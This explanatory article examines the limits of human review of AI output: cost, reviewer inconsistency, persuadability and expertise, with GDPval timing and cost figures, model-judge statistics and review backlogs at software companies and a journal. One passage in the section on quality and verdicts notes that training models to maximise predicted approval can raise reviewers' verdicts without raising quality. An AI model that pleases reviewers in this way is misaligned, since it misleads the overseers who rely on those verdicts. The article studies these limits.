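# The limits of human review of AI outputs: cost, inconsistency, persuadability and work beyond the reviewer's competence

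## What human review of AI output is, and how it can fail

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) judges how good something produced by an AI system is, such as an answer, a summary, code or a draft letter. This judgment is the verdict. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) rely on verdicts to compare models, train the next one and help decide whether a model is fit to release. Anyone who reads an AI-drafted email before sending it is also reviewing AI output, on a smaller scale.

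### Forms of review

Most verdicts take one of four forms. Reviewers may rate an output on a scale, as a customer does by giving a machine-translated letter four stars out of five. They may choose between two outputs, as a best man does when he asks a chatbot for two versions of his speech and keeps one. They may score an output against a rubric, as a teacher does when marking an AI-written lab report with a list that gives two points for a stated hypothesis and takes one off for a missing unit. Or they may judge whether an output is correct, as a bookkeeper does when checking that an AI system added up the invoices properly.

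Whether reviewers compare outputs or score them one by one affects the result. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two outputs, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored outputs individually against a rubric, the higher-level output scored better only 54.2% of the time (counting a tie as half), which is close to chance. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for scoring. However, the better outputs tended to be longer, so some of the lawyers' success may have come from a preference for longer work. Rubric scoring also leaves a record of why an output scored as it did, unlike a bare preference.

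Reviewers' accuracy also depends heavily on who wrote the rubric. In a small test in *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged which output was better in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with model-written ones.

### Who reviews, and what for

Crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, do a lot of the reviewing. Experts review work that requires training, as with the lawyers above, and sometimes several reviewers reach a joint verdict by vote or discussion. The largest group is ordinary users. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other sources online. These self-reports don't show how many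 mistakes people catch.

Developers use human verdicts to score benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare models. Experts can also judge cases in advance, as in an example from Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. Fraud analysts label a batch of transactions as fraudulent or honest, and anyone can later compare a model's output with their labels. Each label is a reference answer, meaning that scorers treat it as true. Before a release, a developer may also weigh people's verdicts on a sample of the new model's outputs along with other evidence.

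The most common and least formal use of human review is deciding whether to accept a piece of work. Doctors, for example, now read and edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details in the drafts can give doctors more editing to do. The editing can be well worth it. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

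Reviewers' verdicts have their most far-reaching effects in training, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that can already write produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and reviewers say which they prefer. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output, with higher scores for the kind that reviewers tended to pick. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. In this last stage, the reward model replaces the reviewers, and nobody reads most of the outputs. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists several assumptions that developers make when they use this method, including that a single model can represent the preferences of many different people.

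### Quality, verdict and prediction

Suppose an AI system writes a summary of a novel that gets the ending wrong and deserves a 2 on a scale of 1 to 7. A reviewer who has not read the novel gives it a 6 because it is clear and fluent. A reward model trained on many such verdicts predicts 5.8. This prediction is accurate, but the error is in the reviewer's verdict, and a better reward model would only copy it more closely. Training the AI system to increase the predicted score can then raise verdicts without raising quality, as researchers who trained models for human approval have observed.

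There is a standard way to write down how verdicts depend on quality. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give every output an ideal score r* and every reviewer a level of commitment θ between 0 and 1. The chance that the reviewer prefers output A to output B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (r*(A) − r*(B))))

If A is better by two points, a fully committed reviewer (θ = 1) picks it 88% of the time, a half-committed one 73%, and one who clicks at random (θ = 0) 50%. Under this formula, a reviewer with any commitment picks the better output more often than not, so a large enough vote will identify it. The formula does not fit the example of the novel, because it accounts for random errors but not for reviewers who all make the same mistake. A hundred people who have not read the book will probably like the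 summary too, and adding another hundred will not help.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of trust

When a verdict is either "right" or "wrong", a reviewer can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 answers, 80 of which are right.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 72 | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
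| Answer is wrong | 6 (false positives) | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

A false positive is a wrong answer that the reviewer approves, and a false negative is a right answer that the reviewer rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer approves, so a reviewer who approves 6 of 20 wrong answers has a false positive rate of 30%.

This reviewer gave the correct verdict 86 times out of 100, but someone who approved everything unread would have been correct 80 times, with a false positive rate of 100%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer when most of the answers are right. The share of approved answers that are wrong also depends on the quality of the incoming work. Of the 78 answers that the reviewer approved, about 8% are wrong. If half the incoming answers were wrong and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, 25% of the approved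 answers would be wrong.

Reliability is how far verdicts on the same output agree, whether between reviewers or for one reviewer over time. Validity is how far verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. Stanford's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Similarly, if a second reviewer approved exactly the same 78 answers as the one in the table, the two would agree completely but both would approve the same six wrong answers. Yang and colleagues warn that reviewers who agree may only be reacting to the same surface features. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no reference answer, so it is tempting to report it in place of validity.

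### How anyone can know that a reviewer erred

To fill in the table above, someone has to know which answers were right. There are three usual ways to find out, and each fails in some cases.

The organiser of a review can test reviewers by hiding items with reference answers among the ordinary ones and counting the errors. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), researchers used hidden test questions for at least a fifth of each crowd worker's judgements, and removed workers who failed more than a set fraction of them (20%, for example). This works only if reviewers cannot spot the test questions. Many surveys instead use attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, but *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that a worker can easily recognise these, pass them and still do the real task badly. In an experiment with 90 annotators,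 Liu and colleagues found that performance on realistic hidden questions separated good annotators from poor ones more sharply than performance on attention checks did.

Badly designed hidden items can change a study's conclusion. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports a study in which people compared compressed video with the original. After testing 26 workers with a suspicious record, the researchers advised that a file's metadata should never match the expected answer, and they redesigned their hidden items. The new items led to the rejection of 38.8% of submissions. With the old items, workers had given lightly compressed video an average of −1.9, on a scale where zero means no difference. With the new ones, the average was −0.09, close to the theoretical expectation that viewers cannot see compression that light.

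Even a well-hidden test question needs an answer that nobody disputes. Liu and colleagues require the answer to be certain, and they pick their questions from the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. Questions chosen this way tend to be easy, so they catch reviewers who are not reading but reveal much less about how careful reviewers handle hard material. If the reference answer is wrong, a reviewer who notices the error and answers correctly is marked wrong.

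Another way to test reviewers is to plant errors in the work they check. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and describe each one, which made it fairly clear whether a later reviewer had caught the bug. The researchers also kept a set of bugs that reviewers had found in ordinary work. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot, but they were not typical of the mistakes that models make. The naturally occurring bugs were typical, but that set is too easy because a person had already caught every bug in it. Neither set shows how often reviewers catch ordinary errors.

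Planted errors must be designed with some care. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers added mistakes to AI-written plans. Each mistake could plausibly have come from misreading the task or reasoning incompletely, so participants had to think about the plan to find it. The researchers concede that the types of error differed between tasks.

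Missing material is harder still. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, not human ones. Between them the systems caught 93. All seven that escaped were deletions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why lawyers should expect the same difficulty with AI-drafted filings: a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing on the page points to a precedent that ought to be there and is not, and the only way to find it is to redo the research. Litvak also did not count false alarms, and without that count a reviewer who objects to everything looks brilliant. (Litvak calls false alarms "false positives", as is usual in error detection, where the positive result is finding an error. In the table above they are the false negatives.)

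The remaining way is to wait until the program crashes, a customer complains, or somebody looks again. McAleese and colleagues rechecked ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and nobody had since challenged. A second contractor, working without help, gave a seriously lower rating in 6% of cases. When an AI critic had flagged a problem and the contractor could read its critique, the figure was 24%. The 24% is a share of flagged answers only, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

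For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker over 60 published AI papers and had people examine all 316 suspected mistakes. The reviewers confirmed 263, more than four per paper. The same checker found only 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted as a test. If real mistakes are about as easy to find as inserted ones, which is far from certain, the 60 papers contain roughly 440. Mistakes that go unfound are the weakness of waiting for errors to come to light. An error is counted only once somebody notices it, so a wrong answer that convinces everyone stays counted as right indefinitely.

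### Four limits

Suppose an AI system summarises a 300-page contract and misstates the termination clause, and the reviewer approves the summary. There are four ordinary explanations.

The limit may be cost, if the reviewer skimmed because checking the summary properly takes more time than anyone will pay for. It may be inconsistency, since reviewers differ from each other and from themselves on another day, and this verdict happened to be wrong. It may be persuadability, if a confident tone or tidy layout swayed the reviewer without making the summary any more correct. Or it may be competence, if the reviewer read the clause with ample time and nobody trying to mislead them, and still could not tell whether the summary was correct.

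One way to tell the four limits apart is to change one thing at a time and see whether the mistake goes away. If the same reviewer catches it when paid to spend two full days with the contract, the limit was cost. If the majority verdict of ten equally qualified people is right, it was inconsistency. If the reviewer objects once the summary is rewritten as a plain list of claims, it was persuadability. If only a contracts lawyer sees the problem, it was competence. Money could also pay for the extra reviewers and the lawyer, so this test counts only more time for the same person as a matter of cost. Huyen remarks that most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for PhD-level mathematics, and if the best available expert can't judge the work, there is nobody better to hire.

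It can be hard to tell whether a reviewer erred through deference or lack of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Greater skill reduced the error but did not remove it. However, the correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures. To separate deference from lack of skill, one would want to know how the same radiologists read the same images without suggestions.

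## What one expert verdict costs

Anyone fluent in French and English can tell within minutes whether an AI-translated menu is any good. Checking an AI-drafted commercial lease might take a property lawyer most of an afternoon. The price of a verdict is mainly the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate. The buyer also has to find and screen reviewers, and pays again for each extra reviewer who judges the same output:

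cost per output = (reviewers × hours each × hourly rate) + (recruitment and overheads ÷ number of outputs)

Suppose three tax lawyers each spend two hours on an AI-written opinion, at $100 an hour. Their time costs $600. If recruiting them cost $3,000 and they review 100 opinions, recruitment adds $30 per opinion.

Longer work takes more hours to review, because the reviewer has to read the output and usually the documents behind it. Specialist reviewers charge a higher rate, because fewer people qualify and most of them already have well-paid jobs. Recruiting them also costs more, because somebody has to check their credentials.

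Much of this spending recurs with every new model, because its outputs need new verdicts. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, used human experts as evaluators and warns that newer models become harder to add as the organisers lose access to those experts. A new panel would give different numbers, which the organisers would have to reconcile with the old ones.

### Pay rates

Mercor, which hires professionals to train and test AI models, says it pays an average of $111 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor advertises $60 to $150 for lawyers and $110 to $250 for doctors, while AI trainers in general average about $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 for civil rights attorneys and $170 for physicists. Fortune (2026) found Mercor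 listings that offered bilingual experts $10. These are all advertised rates, and actual earnings may be lower.

The buyer pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend goes to contractors. At that share, an hour for which the contractor earns $111 costs the customer between $159 and $185. Some of the difference pays for supervision. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor interviews applicants and makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. Some had done this, so customers were paying expert rates for AI-generated critiques.

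High demand can make expert reviewers slow to hire as well as expensive. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that demand for experts was three to four times what the company could supply.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on professional work, and its records include how long experts take to do that work and to review it. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) picked 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy and hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. One task for accountants is to prepare a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. The selection process included a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants got to contribute tasks. Tasks went through an average of five human reviews before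 entering the benchmark.

The researchers published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and ran seven models on them. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the work. Every model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

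Experts often disagreed about which piece was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement, defined as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, averaged 70.8%. This is modest for experienced professionals, since two people picking winners by coin toss would score 50%.

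An average task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, more than a quarter as long as doing the task, and cost $86. That figure is probably too low, because it is based on median wages for each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people this experienced cost more. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, the same review would cost about $202, and at $400 an hour it would cost about $727.

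### Does reviewing a draft save time?

Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate whether an expert saves time by letting a model try first. In their scenario, the expert reviews the model's draft and redoes the whole task if the draft is not good enough. Then

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times faster than the expert's 404 minutes, and had a win rate of 39.0%. If the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output and redoes the 61% that fall short, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task unaided. With review and rework included, GPT-5 goes from 474 times cheaper than the expert to 1.18 times cheaper.

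| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model time only | With review and redoing | If the expert keeps asking for new drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

(Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as a draft that graders rated better than the human's. However, TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives GPT-5's score in the headline chart as 38.8%, and that chart counts ties. The 39.0% in the table probably does too.)

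A model saves time only if the expected time with it is below the time a human needs alone. GPT-5 breaks even when 4.5 + 109 + (1 − win rate) × 404 = 404, which gives a win rate of 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate is well below this, so an expert who reviews its draft first spends about 15% longer on the task. Asking for more drafts does not change the break-even point, since each draft needs another review and has the same chance of success. When a model is below break-even, extra drafts increase the expected time further, as the last column shows for GPT-4o.

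Review time also limits how much faster the process can get. Even if every draft were good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that the process could then be at most 3.56 times faster with GPT-5's drafting time, and about 3.7 times faster if drafts arrived instantly. Only quicker review would raise that limit, for instance if AI-written critiques helped the expert find mistakes sooner.

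The estimate is unfavorable to the models in several ways. Patwardhan and colleagues timed each grader's first review of a task, and people get faster once they know the material. Experts also learn to write better instructions after a failed draft, and few professionals would throw away a nearly finished report and start again. A separate group of experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid just those and accepted the rest, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, 2.2 times faster than working alone. *Counting the Bandages* varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from zero to that of a complete redo, which puts GPT-5's speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56.

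Other simplifications favour the models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the widely repeated claim of a hundredfold speed-up leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work. The formula above includes checking but not specifying. Someone has to write down all the necessary context that GDPval's prompts contain, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average. The estimate also ignores what catastrophic mistakes cost, and roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses involved such mistakes.

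*Counting the Bandages* points out that the formula assumes perfect review. If the expert wrongly approves 30% of the inadequate drafts, there is less to redo, so the expected time falls from 360 minutes to 286 and the speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.41. The formula therefore counts these wrong approvals as a productivity gain, even though they send out inadequate work on 18% of tasks.

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 83.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a win rate of 84.9%, more than double GPT-5's, and GPT-5's drafting and review times, the formula gives about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times faster than an unaided expert. The expert's review takes up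 62% of that time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.

OpenAI has since moved to longer assignments. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, an internal successor that draws on real projects in fields such as consulting and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Longer projects make each verdict more expensive, but they don't necessarily lower the ceiling on time saved, which depends on how long review takes relative to the work.

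### How many verdicts a benchmark needs

A benchmark needs many verdicts because a win rate from a small sample is imprecise. The usual formula for the number of independent comparisons is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the true win rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a win rate near 50% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,400. At $86 each, those comparisons cost some $206,000. At 109 minutes each, they take about 4,360 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the bill to about $826,000.

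Win rates further from 50% take fewer comparisons to measure. For a model that scores 84.9%, about 1,230 are enough, at a cost of $106,000. But people usually want to know which of two models is better, and then both scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are 1.9 points apart. Measuring that gap to within 1.9 points, with independent comparisons against human work, would take nearly 2,900 comparisons for each model and cost almost half a million dollars in total.

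The comparisons should also be independent, which repeated verdicts on the same task are not. With three attempts and three graders, GDPval produced 1,980 comparisons per model from only 220 tasks. If a model is bad at music-tour accounts, all nine verdicts on that task will tend to go against it. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be 2.2 points. If we assume, for illustration, that verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 4.1 points. Hiring another grader for an old task therefore adds less information than hiring one for a new task, although it helps show how much graders disagree.

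### Can model judges remove the cost?

The obvious way to avoid this cost is to have a model give the verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed model judges because human preferences are expensive and laborious to collect, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) still cites the cost and slowness of human review as reasons to use them.

GDPval's automated grader, a model judge, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, only about five points less than experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. The automated grader runs on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often when grading strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons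 (71.9%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

Even a judge with high agreement can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes. B, the more accurate model, shares only five and scores 85.

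*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this reversal happens whenever the models correctly answer every two-option question that the judge does, and some others. It also shows that, without further assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. To separate models two points apart, the judge would need agreement above 99%.

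A few human verdicts can correct for a judge's bias. Suppose a model judge approves 70% of 10,000 outputs. Experts then review a random 200 other outputs and approve 60% of them, while the judge approves 72% of the same 200. The judge is too generous by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. In general,

corrected score = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert score − judge's score) on the small sample

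Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The 10,000 machine verdicts make the first term very precise, but adding more doesn't improve the second term, the correction, which depends on the 200 expert verdicts. Those 200 may be plenty if the judge's verdicts usually match the experts', because the differences are then mostly zero. The correction is uncertain if they often differ, so the standard method gives the judge less weight when it tracks the experts poorly.

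How much this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the experts' scores and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that the share of expert labels saved is at most ρ², even with unlimited machine verdicts. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the correction saves at most half the labels, if these conditions hold:

- Each output has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge also scores it 0 or 1.
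- The outputs with both scores are an independent random sample, and the extra outputs that only the judge scores are a separate independent random sample from the same source.
- The estimate of the model's score is unbiased, and the method does not model how scores depend on the prompt.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test earns a score of 1.
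- The model under test is neither perfect nor hopeless, and the judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on both good and bad outputs.

In a later version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues make random sampling an explicit condition of the theorem and rule out using earlier results to choose which outputs to label. They also cover judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The same limit applies to the standard correction method with these judges if the judge, once recalibrated, gives the true outcome an average probability no higher than the model's score.

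The limit exists because a good model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge is wrong about ten of the 100. If the judge approves five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, only half of its ten rejections are correct. Then ρ² is about 0.20, so the correction saves at most 20% of the expert labels. The saving can reach 44% with an equally accurate judge that rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones.

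In practice, savings are often smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. When judges gave yes-or-no scores, the possible saving was below half except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In earlier studies, such corrections rarely reduced the number of expert labels needed by more than a third.

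GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons. If wins and ties are counted as one outcome, a judge that declared every comparison a win or tie would agree with experts 84.9% of the time. That is well above the roughly 66–72% agreement that the two model judges achieved, so the fourth condition would probably hold. At best, correction would cut the cost of measuring GPT-5.5's score from $106,000 to about $53,000, and more than 600 expert reviews would still be needed.

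The savings can be larger when the judge is more accurate than the model under test, which can happen when that model is weak or when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical limit on savings rises from half the labels to three-quarters. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses outside knowledge, building the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. But those rates have to be obtained first, and Dorner and colleagues caution that a judge's bias can vary widely from one model to the next.

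The theorem also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. If their majority verdict is less accurate than the model under test, collecting thousands more such verdicts reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

All these corrections treat the expert's verdict as correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two of them on four sets of short texts and found that, on average, both did better than a small set of expert labels alone. But it scored the results against other expert labels, which it acknowledges can also be wrong. Two experts agree only 71% of the time on GDPval, so a single expert's verdict is an unreliable basis for corrections there. Having three experts judge each output would make the verdict more reliable, but would raise the cost from $86 to $258 per output.

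## When output grows faster than reviewing capacity

Reviewers can run out of time even when each check is cheap. Suppose a council's planning officer takes 48 minutes to check an application, and so can check ten in an eight-hour day. At $40 an hour, each check costs $32, which the council can easily afford. Then residents start writing their applications with a chatbot, and twelve arrive every day. The officer falls two further behind each day, and after 20 working days 40 applications are waiting.

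The council lacks reviewing capacity, the number of verdicts its reviewers can give in a day. More money would help only slowly, because hiring a second officer may take months and the new officer then has to learn the job. The time experts spend reviewing already limits how much work AI drafts can save, and a backlog adds delay.

### How a backlog builds

Applications can pile up even when fewer than ten arrive on an average day, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes items in order, and the average time from arrival to verdict is

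average time in days = 1 ÷ (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

(This is exact in the long run if items arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.) With a capacity of ten a day, the formula gives:

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a verdict | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
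| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| More than 10 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Raising arrivals from 8 a day to 9.5, an increase of less than 19%, quadruples the average time to two days. The officer still spends 48 minutes on each application, so nearly all of that time is waiting. If the officer could check 11 applications a day instead of 10, the average would fall from two days to two-thirds of a day. If chatbot-written applications take 10% longer to check, capacity falls to about 9.1 a day, and even with only 8 arrivals a day the average time nearly doubles.

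In this model, the officer checks the hundredth application in the pile as carefully as the first, but real reviewers may start to hurry. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article about academic peer review, uses a stylised model in which a journal near its capacity must either accept longer delays or relax its standards, and both problems get worse faster than the workload rises.

### Software companies

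Programmers usually propose a change to a program as a pull request. A colleague reads it and may ask for corrections before approving it, and then somebody merges it into the main code. AI coding agents can write and submit pull requests from a short instruction. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

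Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied how coding agents affected output at more than 700 software companies. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that their data covered 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they worked out when each company adopted AI tools, then compared changes before and after adoption across companies that adopted at different times. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all the companies equally.

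In results the press reported in October 2026, companies that adopted agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often and left 35% more comments per pull request. The rate at which companies completed tasks and features did not change by a statistically significant amount, and those tasks did not get bigger or more complex.

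In the simple queue, 23% more work would raise arrivals from eight a day to 9.84 and the average time from half a day to more than six days. The companies' delays grew far less. One likely reason is that they moved people into reviewing, since the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. If capacity in the model also rises by 14%, the average time goes up by only 28%. Longer reviews could explain why the actual increase was larger. The comparison is rough because the share of employees who review is a poor measure of the hours spent reviewing, and the days before a merge include time authors spend making corrections.

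Slow review may not be the only reason completed work did not increase. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, discussed an earlier version of the study that also found no significant rise in features shipped. The company pointed out that design decisions, testing and coordination between teams can also delay a project, and that developers may spend the time they save on more thorough testing.

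Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. AI tools raised coding activity much more than software releases, and in four major app marketplaces the number of new apps rose moderately while total usage did not. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI work to human work rises by only about 2.5%. Human effort is therefore hard to replace, and it limits what the extra code can achieve.

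### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that using AI accounted for about a 1.46-fold increase.

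More developers were active by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each one. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, these figures imply roughly the following:

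| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more code than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves something without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but it would be surprising if people with twice as much to review all read as carefully as before.

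The delays eventually shrank, but mostly because fewer pull requests were carefully reviewed. The 90th-percentile time to finish a merged pull request peaked at nearly 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For those with a reviewer's written comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. They describe the changes in review but do not claim to have isolated the cause. The timing fits a shortage of reviewers, but the company had also chosen to send more code through automated approval.

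### A journal with volunteer reviewers

Academic journals face the same problem with less money, because their reviewers are usually volunteers. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, report in *More Versus Better* (2026) that submissions have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while the quality of the writing has declined. They attribute nearly all of both changes to AI-generated writing, a conclusion that depends on how well they can detect it.

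WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* describes an analysis of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews by 2,519 people, or about four reviews per reviewer over the whole study. Editors reject many weak submissions before any outside reviewer sees them, which protects the volunteers but gives the editors more work. The journal has had to add deputy editors to its previous team of six. Referees of mathematics papers face a similar burden.

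Some reviewers now use AI themselves, to some degree in more than 30% of the journal's reviews. The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* reports that human-written reviews correlated with the editors' decisions but AI-heavy ones did not, even though the editors had not been told which were which. An AI-written review may therefore leave the editor with almost as much judging to do as before, even if it arrives on time.

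### What gives way

An overloaded team can let the queue grow, read less carefully, check only some of the work, use machines to check it, or take on less work.

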